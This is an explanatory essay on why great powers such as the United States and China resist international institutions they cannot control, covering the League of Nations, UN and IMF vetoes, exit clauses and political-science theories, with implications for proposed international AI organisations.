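# Why great powers resist international institutions they do not control, and what this means for proposed AI organisations

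## Great powers, international institutions and the forms resistance takes

States create international institutions to make common rules, check that members keep them and settle disputes. The strongest states have often helped to found such bodies and then stayed out, or joined and later ignored them or left, particularly where the body could make decisions they could not block. The best-known early case is the League of Nations. President Woodrow Wilson did more than anyone to create it after the First World War, but the US Senate kept the United States from joining. Proposals for an international organisation to regulate artificial intelligence face the same difficulty, because the United States and China build most of the advanced systems and nobody can easily compel either of them.

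### The Senate and the League of Nations

The League's founding rules, the Covenant, formed the first twenty-six articles of the Treaty of Versailles, which Germany and the Allies signed on 28 June 1919. The fight in Washington centred on Article 10, reproduced in Arizona State University's *The Covenant of the League of Nations* (2021). Under this article, members promised to respect one another's territory and independence and to preserve them against outside attack. If an attack came, the League's Council would advise members on how to fulfil that promise. The Council was to seat five wartime Allies, including the United States, and four other members, and most of its decisions required unanimity.

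Wilson thought the unanimity rule made the promise safe. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Treaty of Peace with Germany* (1919) records what he told a group of senators at the White House on 19 August 1919. He argued that the Council could give no advice without the American vote, that every government was free to refuse its advice, and that Article 10 was "a moral, not a legal, obligation". In the same statement he called the article the backbone of the whole Covenant, which fits awkwardly with the rest of his argument. The American vote was also a weaker safeguard than he suggested. Under Article 15 the votes of the parties to a dispute did not count, so the United States could stop the League from advising on other countries' wars but could not stop a report on a dispute of its own. Wilson more or less conceded this, remarking that in such a case "the trouble is hers anyhow".

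Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican leader in the Senate and chairman of its Foreign Relations Committee, did not object to every kind of league. Brookings' *The Sovereignty Wars* (2017) recounts his debate with A. Lawrence Lowell, the president of Harvard, in Boston in March 1919. Lodge said that he wanted his country to be master of its fate and did not want to "submit her to a vote of other nations". Lowell answered that the League's Council had no power to order anybody to do anything.

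Lodge proposed fourteen reservations, conditions that the Senate would attach to its consent. The United States would owe no country protection under Article 10 unless Congress voted for it in the particular case. It alone would decide which questions were domestic, including immigration and tariffs, and it alone would interpret the Monroe Doctrine, its long-standing policy of keeping outside powers out of the Americas. If it left the League, it alone would judge whether it had met its obligations. It would pay nothing unless Congress appropriated the money, and it could exceed an agreed limit on armaments when at war or threatened with invasion. It would not be bound by any decision in which one member and its dominions had together cast more than one vote, a condition that applied to the British Empire. The ratification could take effect only after at least three of Britain, France, Italy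 and Japan had accepted the reservations.

Several of these conditions changed little in the Covenant except who would make the decisions. Wilson had already taken the senators' complaints of early 1919 back to Paris and secured an explicit right of withdrawal, a clause protecting the Monroe Doctrine and a bar on League recommendations in domestic matters. But the final text let the Council decide whether a matter was domestic, while Lodge's version gave that decision to Washington.

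*The Treaty of Peace with Germany in the United States Senate* (Finch 1920) records three Senate votes. On 19 November 1919 the treaty with reservations lost by 39 to 55, and the treaty without them lost by 38 to 53. On 19 March 1920 a version with reservations won a majority, 49 to 35, but fell seven votes short of the two-thirds that the Constitution requires. Wilson had told his supporters to vote against it, even though Britain and France had indicated that they would accept Lodge's terms. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Senate Rejection of the Treaty of Versailles* concludes that the treaty would probably have passed if he had compromised. The vote count supports that judgement, because only about a dozen senators, the "irreconcilables", rejected any league, which leaves some two dozen of the 35 noes on Wilson's own side. In 1921 the United States made a separate peace with Germany,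 which excluded the Covenant and any League action to which the United States had not expressly consented, according to the Office of the Historian's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*.

### The two-thirds rule

Many later American dealings with international bodies have faced the same requirement that two-thirds of the Senate approve a treaty. According to the U.S. Senate's *Advice and Consent*, the drafters of the Constitution first proposed giving the treaty power to the Senate alone, then divided it between the president and the Senate, and added the two-thirds condition late in their work. They had a precedent, since a treaty under the Continental Congress needed the approval of nine of the thirteen states. Delegates from small states wanted treaties decided in a chamber where each state had an equal say.

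The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) sets out the present procedure. The president submits a treaty to the Senate, where it goes to the Foreign Relations Committee. The committee can report it to the full Senate or leave it pending indefinitely, from one Congress to the next. On the floor, a simple majority can attach reservations, but the final resolution needs two-thirds of the senators present and voting. That vote gives the Senate's consent, and the president then carries out the ratification.

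The gap between the two thresholds lets opponents attach conditions to a treaty and then vote against it. On 18 March 1920 the reservation on Article 10 passed by 54 to 26, just over two-thirds of those voting (Voteview, *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 261*). The next day the treaty, with this reservation attached, fell short. The most likely explanation is that irreconcilables had helped to pass the reservation even though they meant to defeat the treaty.

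When all hundred senators vote, 34 can defeat a treaty. Formal defeats are rare, though. Whitney, in *The President as Chief Diplomat*, counts fewer than two dozen since the 1790s, against hundreds of approvals. That count understates how often treaties fail, because it omits those that wait in committee for decades and those that presidents never submit because they expect to lose. Presidents can also conclude executive agreements, which do not go to the Senate, as the National Archives' *Locating Information on Historical Treaties in U.S. Senate Records* explains. The use of these agreements has grown greatly since the Second World War, partly because a two-thirds majority is so hard to reach, but the next president can often drop them.

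### Great powers and multilateral institutions

A great power is a state with enough military, economic or technological strength that others cannot easily compel it. Nuno Monteiro's narrower definition, which Lawfare discusses, stresses international reach and the capacity to act alone, and on that basis he argues that only the United States qualifies. Kenneth Waltz looked beyond military capacity. The wider measure suits the study of institutions better, because a state can use markets or technology as well as arms to resist one. It includes the United States, China and the Soviet Union (Russia since 1991), and between the world wars it also included Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan.

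A multilateral institution is a treaty, organisation or court through which three or more states make, monitor or enforce common rules. The political scientist John Ruggie, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Multilateralism*, held that the rules must also rest on "generalized principles of conduct" that disregard the particular interests of any one party. On that view, a powerful state that asks for special terms is asking the others to make the arrangement less multilateral.

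Most of the cases studied are American. The Senate publishes its hearings and records how each senator votes, while comparable deliberations in Moscow and Beijing mostly stay closed. The number of American examples therefore reflects the openness of the American record and does not by itself show that the United States resists more than other great powers.

### Where a state can resist

Resistance means rejecting, weakening, evading, defunding, leaving, punishing or replacing an institution to escape its authority. Great powers can resist a treaty at nearly every stage of its existence.

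While governments are negotiating a text, a state can weaken the draft or walk out. Germany walked out of the League's disarmament conference on 14 October 1933, complaining that the heavily armed states would not disarm and that it could not get equal rights. The conference's president replied that the programme under study provided for that equality.

The next step is signature, which signals that a government approves the text and intends to seek ratification, but does not ordinarily bind the state to the treaty's terms yet. The simplest form of resistance is not to sign. China, for example, voted against the founding statute of the International Criminal Court in 1998 and has never signed it.

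A state ratifies a treaty when it formally accepts it as binding, and a reservation is a statement, made on joining, that excludes or changes the effect of a provision for that state. The long American effort to join the Permanent Court of International Justice, the League-era world court, shows how both ratification and reservations can be used to keep a court at a distance. In January 1926 the Senate agreed to join subject to five reservations, some of which the existing members found unacceptable, according to the Office of the Historian. A conference in 1929 produced a new protocol to let the United States in. In January 1935 the Senate voted 52 to 36 in favour of the protocol, again seven votes short of the two-thirds majority required.

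A large contributor can put strong pressure on an existing institution by withholding its share of the funding without giving up its seat. In the 1990s Senator Jesse Helms, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, withheld American dues to the United Nations to force reforms.

A member can also stay in an institution and break its rules. On 7 October 1935, members of the League Council found that Italy had violated the Covenant by invading Ethiopia. League members imposed economic sanctions, but Italy occupied the country anyway, and the League lifted the sanctions in July 1936.

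The last step is withdrawal. On 24 February 1933 the League's Assembly adopted a resolution that found against Japan over its conduct in Manchuria. Japan cast the only vote against, but under Article 15 that vote did not count. The Assembly had used against a great power the provision that undercut Wilson's reassurance in 1919. A month later Japan gave the two years' notice that the Covenant required. Great powers still withdraw from institutions, as the American departures of 2026 showed.

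Two other forms of resistance take place outside the treaty. The first is to punish an institution's staff or the people who help them. In 2020 the United States imposed sanctions on the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, and in 2023 Russia put her successor on its wanted list after the court issued a warrant for President Vladimir Putin. The second is to found a rival institution in which the state has more say. Many in Washington saw the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank as such a rival because China launched it and holds the largest share of its votes, and because its work overlaps with the World Bank's. But the two banks also finance projects together, so they are rivals only to a degree. It is similarly unclear how far the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, would be a rival.

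### What only looks like resistance

A state can refuse to sign, pay or comply for reasons that have little to do with an institution's authority, but from outside this may look the same as resisting that authority.

A great power may simply dislike the rule. One way to test this is to ask whether the objection would go away if the same body, with the same powers, had a different rule. China's objection in 1919 was to the terms. It refused to sign the treaty with Germany because of three articles on Shantung, a Chinese province, but joined the League in July 1920 through the peace treaty with Austria, which contained the same Covenant without those articles. Lodge's reservation on domestic questions was not an objection to the rule, since he accepted the Covenant's principle that the League should stay out of such questions but disagreed with it about who would decide which questions were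 domestic.

Free-riding means enjoying what others' efforts produce without bearing a share. A free-rider wants the institution to succeed and to keep binding everybody else. American governments have long accused NATO allies that spend little on defence of free-riding, but nobody supposes that those allies want the alliance to fail. A free-riding state therefore leaves the institution alone to do its work. Germany, by contrast, grew steadily more hostile to the League after giving notice of withdrawal in October 1933, and eventually used its influence openly to block the League's work.

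States may also fail to comply because they lack money, skilled people or administrative control. An institution can test for this by offering help or more time and seeing whether the state then complies. Honduras, Hungary, Nicaragua, Paraguay and Peru all owed the League money when their membership ended. They had contracts to pay off the arrears in yearly instalments, which suggests that they accepted the debt, but all of them fell behind after 1940. It is hard to tell whether they could not pay or preferred to let others fund the budget. The Helms case is easier to judge, because the United States could afford its dues and he attached demands to the money.

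These tests depend on judging what a state would have done under other conditions, and governments do not always describe their motives honestly. A single decision can also reflect several motives. In the Senate vote of March 1920, the irreconcilables opposed the League outright, while most of the 49 senators who voted yes wanted to join but keep the final decision on the questions Lodge had listed. The Democrats who followed Wilson supported the League but voted no because they thought the reservations would cripple it, and their votes kept the United States out.

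## What it means to control an international institution

People use the word "control" for a state's power to block an international institution's actions, to exempt itself from obligations, or to direct what the institution does. A state can have one of these powers without the others. In the fight over the League of Nations, Wilson relied on the American seat in the Council to block unwelcome advice, while Lodge wanted conditions that would exempt the United States entirely from some obligations. Neither man claimed that Washington would be able to direct the League.

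The power to direct is the ability to get an institution to do what a state wants. The power to block is the ability to stop it from acting, by using a veto, holding a large share of the votes or withholding a contribution. An exemption is a rule or practice that leaves a state outside obligations that bind others. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, treat the rules for controlling an institution as one of five main dimensions of its design, along with membership, scope, centralisation and flexibility. They argue that governments fight over design because it affects outcomes and is hard to change later.

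### The veto in the UN Security Council

The UN Security Council has fifteen members, and five of them (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) hold permanent seats. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a decision needs nine votes, and any permanent member can block it by voting against it, except on questions of procedure. By long practice, a permanent member that abstains does not block the decision.

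The veto gives each of the five permanent members a strong power to block the UN Security Council but very little power to direct it. In March 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain wanted a resolution authorising force against Iraq. They could not find the nine votes they needed, and the American veto could not supply them. France was also threatening a veto, so the three countries dropped the draft. The invasion went ahead a few days later without the resolution.

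Even the power to block has limits. On 25 February 2022 Russia vetoed a draft Security Council resolution against its invasion of Ukraine. Two days later the Council called an emergency session of the General Assembly, where every member state has one vote. Russia voted against the session but could not veto it, because the veto does not apply to procedural decisions. On 2 March the Assembly demanded by 141 votes to 5 that Russia withdraw. But the Assembly could not enforce its demand, and Russia's veto had already stopped the Security Council, which has enforcement powers, from acting.

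The UN Charter's ban on the use of force applies to the five permanent members of the Security Council as it does to every other member. But the veto protects them from enforcement, and they can use it to protect their friends too. Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council is seeking a peaceful settlement, much as Article 15 of the League of Nations Covenant discounted the votes of the parties. The requirement does not cover decisions on sanctions or force, and members have rarely insisted on it.

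Each permanent member can also block any attempt to remove its veto, because under Article 108 an amendment to the Charter takes effect only after two-thirds of all members, including the five permanent ones, have ratified it. As Koremenos and colleagues point out, Japan and Germany have not been able to undo the decision of 1944–45 that left them without permanent seats.

### Majority voting at the IAEA

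The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has a Board of Governors with 35 members, each with one vote. The Board takes most decisions by a simple majority of those voting, but needs a two-thirds majority for the budget and a few other matters. The countries most advanced in nuclear technology can count on keeping their seats, because the outgoing Board designates them, but none of them has a veto. On 3 March 2022 the Board voted 26 to 2 to call on Russia to stop its actions at Ukrainian nuclear sites, with Russia and China voting against. Although Russia could not block the resolution, it was able to ignore it, and its troops took the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant the next day.

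The great powers have an exemption at the IAEA. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the five permanent members of the Security Council as nuclear-weapon states. Only the other parties must accept inspection of all their nuclear material, while the five choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection. The five also have protection at the enforcement stage, because the IAEA's Board reports a country that breaks its inspection agreement to the Security Council, where any of them can veto action.

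### How 16.49 per cent becomes a veto at the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial crisis, gives more votes to members that commit more money. All members have the same number of basic votes, which together make up 5.502 per cent of the total. Each member also has one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (the Fund's unit of account) in its quota, the sum it commits to the Fund. According to IMF figures for 2012, the United States had 421,961 votes and Tuvalu had 755, of which nearly all were basic votes.

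The United States now has 16.49 per cent of the votes in the International Monetary Fund, more than any other member, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025). Major policy decisions need 85 per cent, so any member with more than 15 per cent can veto them. Even if all 190 other members agree on a change, they have only 83.51 per cent between them. Most day-to-day decisions, including the approval of individual loans, need only half of the votes. The United States can neither block nor approve these decisions alone, and to pass a loan it would need the support of members with another 33.51 per cent.

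The United States has taken care to keep its veto. In 1978, when the American share of the votes had slipped to about a fifth, the members raised the threshold from 80 to 85 per cent. *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the United States has since let its share fall further so that new countries could join, but not far enough to lose the veto. Other members can also block decisions that need 85 per cent if they vote together. European Union countries have about a quarter of the votes, but China has only about 6 per cent and cannot block a decision alone.

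The United States can block an IMF reform by failing to act. In December 2010 the IMF's governors agreed to increase its resources and give emerging economies more say. According to the Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2014), key parts of the package needed acceptance by three-fifths of the members, holding 85 per cent of the votes, so they could not take effect until the United States accepted. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* reports that US acceptance took about five years, largely because the president and Congress could not agree.

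In 2023 the IMF's governors approved a 50 per cent increase in quotas. The Biden and Trump administrations both asked Congress to authorise the American part, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still working to secure approval in October 2026, according to IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*. The increase would not change voting shares, so delaying it does not protect the American veto. By withholding its approval, Congress can use that veto against the administration's wishes.

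### Influence outside the voting rules

American influence over IMF lending comes from more than votes. The political scientist Randall Stone, in *Controlling Institutions*, starts from outside options, meaning what a state can obtain without the institution. A state with good outside options cannot credibly promise to obey a decision that hurts it badly, so the other members tolerate informal procedures that keep it from leaving. In Stone's account, the formal rules apply in ordinary times, and the leading state takes control informally when the stakes are high. If it does this too often, the institution loses the legitimacy that made it useful. Gruber (2009), in *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, similarly argues that the states with the most influence over a new institution's design are those that would mind least if it did not exist, or that can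 remove the status quo as an option for the others.

Money is the most obvious informal channel of control. The United States has committed about $188 billion to the IMF's main lending account, which the other members would struggle to replace. Staff appointments are another channel. By custom, the president of the World Bank and the first deputy managing director of the IMF have always been Americans, and a Chinese citizen has held one of the IMF's other deputy posts for more than a decade. In 2025 the IMF made Bessent's former chief of staff, Daniel Katz, its first deputy. GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions* adds that the Fund reportedly dropped the economist Ricardo Reis as a candidate for chief economist after he criticised American tariffs. The job went to Silvana Tenreyro, who had also criticised the tariffs but was reputed to be less confrontational,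 so any political test was not strict.

Hosting an institution also gives a state some control over it. The IMF's founding articles place its head office in the country with the largest quota, the United States, and its staff work within walking distance of the US Treasury. A host government also decides whom to admit to the country, though members can get around a refusal with some difficulty. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, so the UN General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva to hear him.

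A powerful member can also influence what an institution works on. Bessent complained in April 2025 that the IMF focused too much on climate, gender and social issues, and the Fund then cut back some of that work. China has put similar pressure on the World Bank. According to the Congressional Research Service, Chinese officials reportedly blocked a report recommending reform of China's state-owned companies and pressed Bank staff to improve China's rating in one of the Bank's main publications.

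The threat to go elsewhere can strengthen all of these. In 2018 President Trump threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms for international mail, but stayed after winning lower costs for the United States (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026, *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*). China went further and built an alternative, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which many observers trace partly to Chinese discontent with the country's voting share at the older institutions. China has 26.4 per cent of the votes at the new bank, and the most important decisions need three-quarters, so it can veto them, as the United States can at the IMF.

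Several studies suggest that American allies get more favourable IMF programmes than other countries do, but allies may also differ from other borrowers in other ways. Single cases are hard to interpret too. In spring 2025, at American urging, the IMF agreed to lend $20 billion to Argentina, whose president is close to Trump. But Argentina was already the Fund's largest debtor, so the Fund had its own reason to keep the country solvent. If American pressure did decide the matter, the United States had the power to direct the decision without a formal power to block it, because its votes alone could neither have passed the loan nor stopped it.

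The Trump administration withdrew from 66 international bodies but stayed in the IMF. GZERO Media concludes that the administration opposes institutions that it cannot influence or whose priorities conflict with its own. Influence and shared priorities are hard to separate in the IMF's case, because the Fund moved towards American priorities while the United States was pressing it to.

### Vetoes and the right to leave

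Small states can expect to lose many votes in a body that the strong dominate, so they need a reason to join. The founders might offer them either a veto or a legal right to leave. *Insuring the weak*, by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, examines how often the two occur together in 264 organisations founded since 1944.

| Voting rule | Organisations | With an exit clause | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
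| Unanimity (every member has a veto) | 94 | 39 | 41% |
| Majority, one vote each | 122 | 70 | 57% |
| Weighted votes | 48 | 37 | 77% |

Exit clauses are most common where weaker members have the least chance of blocking a decision. The researchers explain this with a model of two blocs, a core that can win votes and a weaker bloc that cannot. Suppose the weaker bloc gains *b* from membership, and leaving without a legal right to do so costs it *c*. If it has neither a veto nor an exit right, the core can impose policies that cost it up to *b* + *c* before it walks out. It then ends up at −*c*, worse off than if it had never joined, so it will refuse to join. If it can leave freely, the core has to stop at *b*, and the weaker bloc ends up no worse off than outside. With a veto it keeps the whole of *b*. A state that fears losing votes should therefore prefer a veto, while the core would rather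 grant an exit right. (This holds when nobody gains much by breaking the rules while the others keep them. If such gains are large, weaker states may join with neither protection, because the core has to treat them well to keep them.)

"Weak" here means weak in votes. A great power whose aims differ from the majority's can be in the same position, and has the same reasons to want protection. The figures do not prove that founders trade vetoes for exit rights, since founders settle both at the same time and other features of the organisation may explain both choices. There is more direct evidence for the IMF. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans report in *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* that, when the IMF was founded, an adviser to the US State Department argued that the right to withdraw "acts as a brake" on members with larger votes.

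The same article finds that exit clauses do not make withdrawal more likely. Poland left the IMF in 1950, Cuba in 1964 and Indonesia in 1965, but few others have followed. Even an unused clause can have an effect, because a core that fears departures will moderate its demands. *Insuring the weak* warns, however, that in the long run exit clauses could lead to more departures if the nature of the cooperation changes.

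Withdrawals are uncommon. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count 387 between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries and organisations. They estimate that states carry out only about 10 per cent of their threats to leave, and that about half of those that leave come back. States were more likely to withdraw if their power was declining or their preferences had moved away from those of other members. Organisations with more authority did not lose members more often.

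That last finding seems to count against the idea that states resist outside authority, but it covers only states that had joined. The United States never joined the League, so it is not among the countries that left. States may also join strong institutions only when they already have a veto or an exemption in them. And an average across nearly two hundred countries is weak evidence about the few that others cannot easily compel.

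### When every rival wants a veto

China's economy made up 17.7 per cent of world output in 2024. If China had the same share of IMF votes, it would have more than the 15 per cent needed for a veto of its own. The Fund could probably still function, because it could approve loans by simple majority.

A body that has to inspect or punish its members would have more trouble. The United States is unlikely to join one in which China and its friends can outvote it, and China has the same worry about the United States. If each had a veto over every decision, both could join safely, but the body could not act against either of them or any country that either chose to protect. The UN Security Council has this problem. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for controlling atomic energy, tried to avoid it by removing the veto over punishment. Any AI organisation that wants both countries as members,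 including the World AI Cooperation Organization, faces the same difficulty with voting.

Daßler and colleagues suggest giving declining and rising powers special vetoes or senior posts, and making powerful members pay a penalty if they leave. They think vetoes keep dissatisfied states from leaving and encourage members to talk, but that declining powers now also use them to obstruct. Special vetoes would probably help to keep great powers in. The penalties are less convincing, because a great power would have to agree to them in advance and then pay them after leaving, when the other members would have the least leverage over it.

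Founders could instead limit the veto to certain decisions. The IMF needs 85 per cent of the votes to change its rules or quotas but only half to approve a loan. In an inspection body built this way, a great power could block any extension of the body's authority but not a finding against itself. The IAEA's Board can already make such findings by majority vote. The five nuclear powers seem to accept this partly because the Agency cannot impose inspections on them.

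## Explanations of why great powers resist, and why they sometimes bind themselves

Voting rules can protect a great power inside an institution, but they do not explain why a state insists on protection in one body and does without it in another. The United States did without it in 1995, when it accepted binding rulings on trade disputes at the World Trade Organization. Political scientists have offered at least five explanations for resistance, and one influential argument for why a dominant state might choose to limit itself. Almost any of them can explain a single case in hindsight, so it helps to ask what evidence would count against each.

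### Better outside options

A state that can get what it wants without an institution has little reason to accept bad decisions from it. Stone's account of American influence at the IMF starts from this idea, and Lipscy (2017), in *Renegotiating the World Order*, uses it to explain why some institutions change quickly to satisfy unhappy members while others do not. Many kinds of donor can give development aid, so a government that dislikes the World Bank can lend through another bank or on its own, and its threat to leave is credible. Managing a financial crisis, by contrast, takes worldwide surveillance of banks, a great deal of money at short notice and political cover for imposing harsh conditions. A single universal body does this best, so a government that dislikes the IMF has no comparable alternative.

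Japan's campaign for more influence at the World Bank and the IMF in the early 1980s provides a test. Japan, then the world's second-largest economy, threatened to withhold money from both unless it got more votes, more Japanese staff and more respect for its ideas about development. Lipscy finds that it achieved its aims much faster at the World Bank than at the IMF. The two institutions have nearly the same members, similar voting rules and headquarters in the same city, so the difference in their work is the most likely cause. But the comparison measures how readily an institution changes, which is only indirect evidence of how hard states resist.

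If outside options drive resistance, a great power should resist an institution more when it can act alone or with a few allies than when it needs nearly every other country. Evidence that great powers regularly leave institutions they cannot replace would count against this explanation. Gruber adds that a strong state can make other countries' alternatives worse, for instance by going ahead with a few partners and leaving the rest to join late or lose out.

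A state that can leave an institution with little loss does not necessarily have leverage over it. In 1984 the United States left UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, where every member has one vote. The United States paid the largest share of the budget, but countries sympathetic to the Soviet bloc frequently outvoted it. It had asked for a rule that decisions must have the major contributors' support, and the other members refused. An American official predicted that the threat of withdrawal would speed up reform, but Lipscy dates serious reform to 1999. The United States stayed away for nearly twenty years.

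### Sovereignty costs

A state may also object to handing over a decision even when it expects to like the result. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) calls this loss of authority a sovereignty cost. It is small when a state only accepts a rule close to its own practice. It grows when an outside body gains authority to interpret or enforce the rule, and is greatest when that authority covers national security or a government's relations with its own citizens. States can reduce it by keeping a rule vague or non-binding, or by not giving anyone the power to judge compliance.

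All states face such losses, so these losses alone don't explain why great powers resist more. The most likely reason is that a great power gives up choices it could really have made. A small country whose defence already depends on an ally loses less when it accepts limits on its weapons.

This explanation implies that, among institutions dealing with the same subject, great powers should most strongly resist those with the most authority. Lodge's reservations fit this well, since several left the Covenant's rules alone and moved only the final decision to Washington. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that organisations with more authority do not lose members more often, which counts against the explanation, but only for states that had already joined.

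### Fear that a rival will gain more

John Mearsheimer's *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994/95) gives a harsher explanation. In the summary given by Choi (2021) in *The Post-Power Shift Effectiveness of International Security Institutions*, no authority stands above states, every state has some capacity to attack, and none can be sure what the others intend. States that want to survive therefore compare their gains with their rivals'. Suppose an agreement would raise one country's income by 2 per cent and its rival's by 5 per cent. Both would be richer, but the country with the smaller gain might refuse because the rival could spend the difference on arms. On this view, institutions reflect the balance of power and have little effect of their own.

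A great power should then accept unequal gains more readily from an ally than from a rival, and institutions should decline when the balance of power that produced them changes. Mearsheimer wrote that without the Soviet threat, NATO would have to disappear or adapt to the new distribution of power. NATO survived and took in new members, which counts against the stronger version of the theory, although "adapt" is loose enough to cover much of what happened.

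Fear of a rival's gains can also make a state join. The United States returned to UNESCO in 2023 partly because, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, it feared that its absence would give China more influence over global standards. Concern about relative gains therefore predicts refusal only if staying out hurts the rival more than the state itself. If the institution will go ahead anyway, the same concern may favour joining.

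### A contest between types of government

Owen (2025), in *Why Great Powers Compete to Control International Institutions*, argues that institutions make the world easier for one type of government than for others. Governments see the survival of their own type as a core interest, and great powers are strong enough to shape institutions to favour it. A democracy and a one-party state may therefore fight over an institution's rules even when neither expects to gain much money or security, because each fears that the rules the other wants will slowly undermine its system at home.

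Owen tests this on great-power relations from 1919 to 1939. Germany, Japan and Italy left the League, which fits the argument, although all three also wanted territory that the Covenant protected. The American refusal to join is harder to explain. Other democracies dominated the League's Council, yet Lodge objected to their votes too, and he aimed one of his reservations at the British Empire. If contests over types of government were the main cause of resistance, democracies should have much less trouble accepting one another's authority.

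The theory is better at explaining why great powers compete to control institutions they could ignore. It also implies that China and the United States would distrust each other's proposals even if the voting rules were fair to both.

### Domestic politics

The explanations so far treat a great power as a single decision-maker. Andrew Moravcsik, in *The Paradox of U.S. Human Rights Policy* (2005), asks why a country that promotes human rights abroad so often rejects human rights treaties. He points to four conditions: the United States is very powerful, it has long been a stable democracy, it has a strong conservative minority, and its constitution gives such a minority many chances to block a treaty. Power alone would not produce the refusal, but it contributes, because a powerful and stable democracy gains little from outside enforcement and so the treaty's supporters have less to offer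 the doubters.

If Moravcsik is right, American policy towards the same institution should change with the people in office, even when the country's power and the institution's rules stay much the same. The United States rejoined UNESCO in 2003 under President George W. Bush, left in 2018 under President Trump, returned in 2023 under President Biden, and is due to leave again on 31 December 2026. American power did not rise and fall with these decisions. Party does not fully explain them either, since Bush, like Trump, was a Republican. His administration cited reforms of UNESCO's budget and hiring, and it also wanted international support for the Iraq war.

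The explanation based on domestic veto points is harder to test outside the United States. The leaders of China and Russia do not need a two-thirds vote from a chamber that their opponents might control. If veto points were the main cause of resistance to outside authority, both countries should resist it much less than the United States does, but nothing in their treatment of the International Criminal Court suggests that they do.

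### Why a dominant state might limit itself

In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) asks why a country at the height of its power would agree to rules that also limited it. In 1945 the United States was stronger than any state had been after a major war, yet between 1944 and 1951 it led the creation of the IMF, the World Bank, the United Nations, NATO and a set of Asian alliances.

Ikenberry argues that a victorious state can dominate the others, go home, or turn its temporary advantage into a lasting order. A lasting order requires the cooperation of weaker states, which fear both domination and abandonment. The leading state reassures them by accepting limits on how it uses its power. In return, they commit to arrangements that it likes and that may still favour it after it weakens. Ikenberry compares this with a constitution, under which the losers of an election accept defeat because the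 winners cannot do whatever they like. He says such institutions "limit the returns to power".

The bargain is more likely when the gap in power is wider, because the leader has more to offer and the weaker states have more to fear. Democracies are also more likely to reach it, because their commitments are more believable than those of other governments. China should therefore find it harder than the United States to reassure the members of an institution it leads. The theory would fail if dominant democracies did not build binding institutions after major wars, or if those institutions collapsed as soon as the balance of power shifted. The League of Nations is partial evidence against the theory, since Wilson proposed such a bargain and the Senate refused it. Ikenberry argues that conditions were better in 1945. The Western institutions built then survived the shift in power at the end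 of the Cold War, which supports his theory.

One objection is that the limits on the United States were never very tight. Ikenberry himself writes that it tried to bind others while "leaving itself as unencumbered as possible". It kept vetoes in the Security Council and over major IMF decisions. Choi goes further and argues that security institutions best survive a change in the balance of power when they contain only one great power and their rules mainly constrain small powers. His three cases are the Concert of Europe, a nineteenth-century arrangement among the great powers that broke down in the Crimean War, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and NATO. The Concert's rules applied to great and small powers alike, while the rules of the other two mostly restrict countries without nuclear weapons. Three cases cannot settle the matter, particularly since NATO's survival fits both theories.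 Ikenberry attributes it to American restraint, while Choi argues that no such restraint was needed. The best evidence for choosing between them would be whether the United States obeyed decisions that went against it on something it cared about.

Stokes, writing about Trump's foreign policy, asks why a dominant state would keep paying to maintain an order. It might be generous, it might force others to repay it, or it might gain more from its position than it spends, without coercing anyone. If the last explanation is right, the United States benefited from maintaining the order after 1945, and its apparent self-restraint lasted because of those benefits. Ikenberry could accept much of this, since he also thinks the leader gains in the long run. But if restraint depends on those gains, a government that no longer believes in them has no reason to restrain itself.

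Timing is a more serious problem for Ikenberry's argument. In his account, a leading state accepts limits early so that the institution will protect its interests after the state declines. But Daßler and colleagues point out that declining powers lose voting shares, find it harder to assemble majorities, and see their special relationships with an institution's staff weaken. The limits they accepted when they expected to win most votes then begin to constrain them. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that declining countries leave more often because they want to use their bargaining strength before it shrinks further, while rising powers can wait. If that pattern holds for dominant states too, the founder is most likely to leave the institutions Ikenberry describes just when they are supposed to protect its interests.

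### A small model of joining

Most of these arguments concern the same calculation but differ on which part matters most. The following model illustrates the calculation with invented numbers.

Let *B* be what a state gains when other countries comply with the rules, and *C* what its own compliance costs. Let *p* be the chance that the institution makes a harmful decision that the state cannot block, and *L* the loss from that decision. *U* is the state's outside option. The state joins if

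*B* − *C* − *pL* ≥ *U*.

If *B* = 10, *C* = 4, *p* = 0.25 and *L* = 8, the expected loss from harmful decisions is 0.25 × 8 = 2, so membership is worth 10 − 4 − 2 = 4. A weak state that would get 1 from acting alone joins, while a strong state that would get 5 from acting alone stays out, even though both face the same rules and the same risk.

| Arrangement | Value of joining | Weak state (*U* = 1) | Strong state (*U* = 5) |
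|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | 10 − 4 − 2 = 4 | Joins | Stays out |
| The state has a veto | 10 − 4 − 0 = 6 | Joins | Joins |
| Its rivals have vetoes too, and *B* falls to 8 | 8 − 4 − 0 = 4 | Joins | Stays out |

A veto persuades the strong state to join because it reduces *p* to zero. But if its rivals also get vetoes, they can protect themselves when they break the rules, so the strong state's gain from their compliance, *B*, falls. If *B* falls to 8, membership is again worth only 4. With these numbers, the strong state can tolerate a fall in *B* from 10 to 9, but no more.

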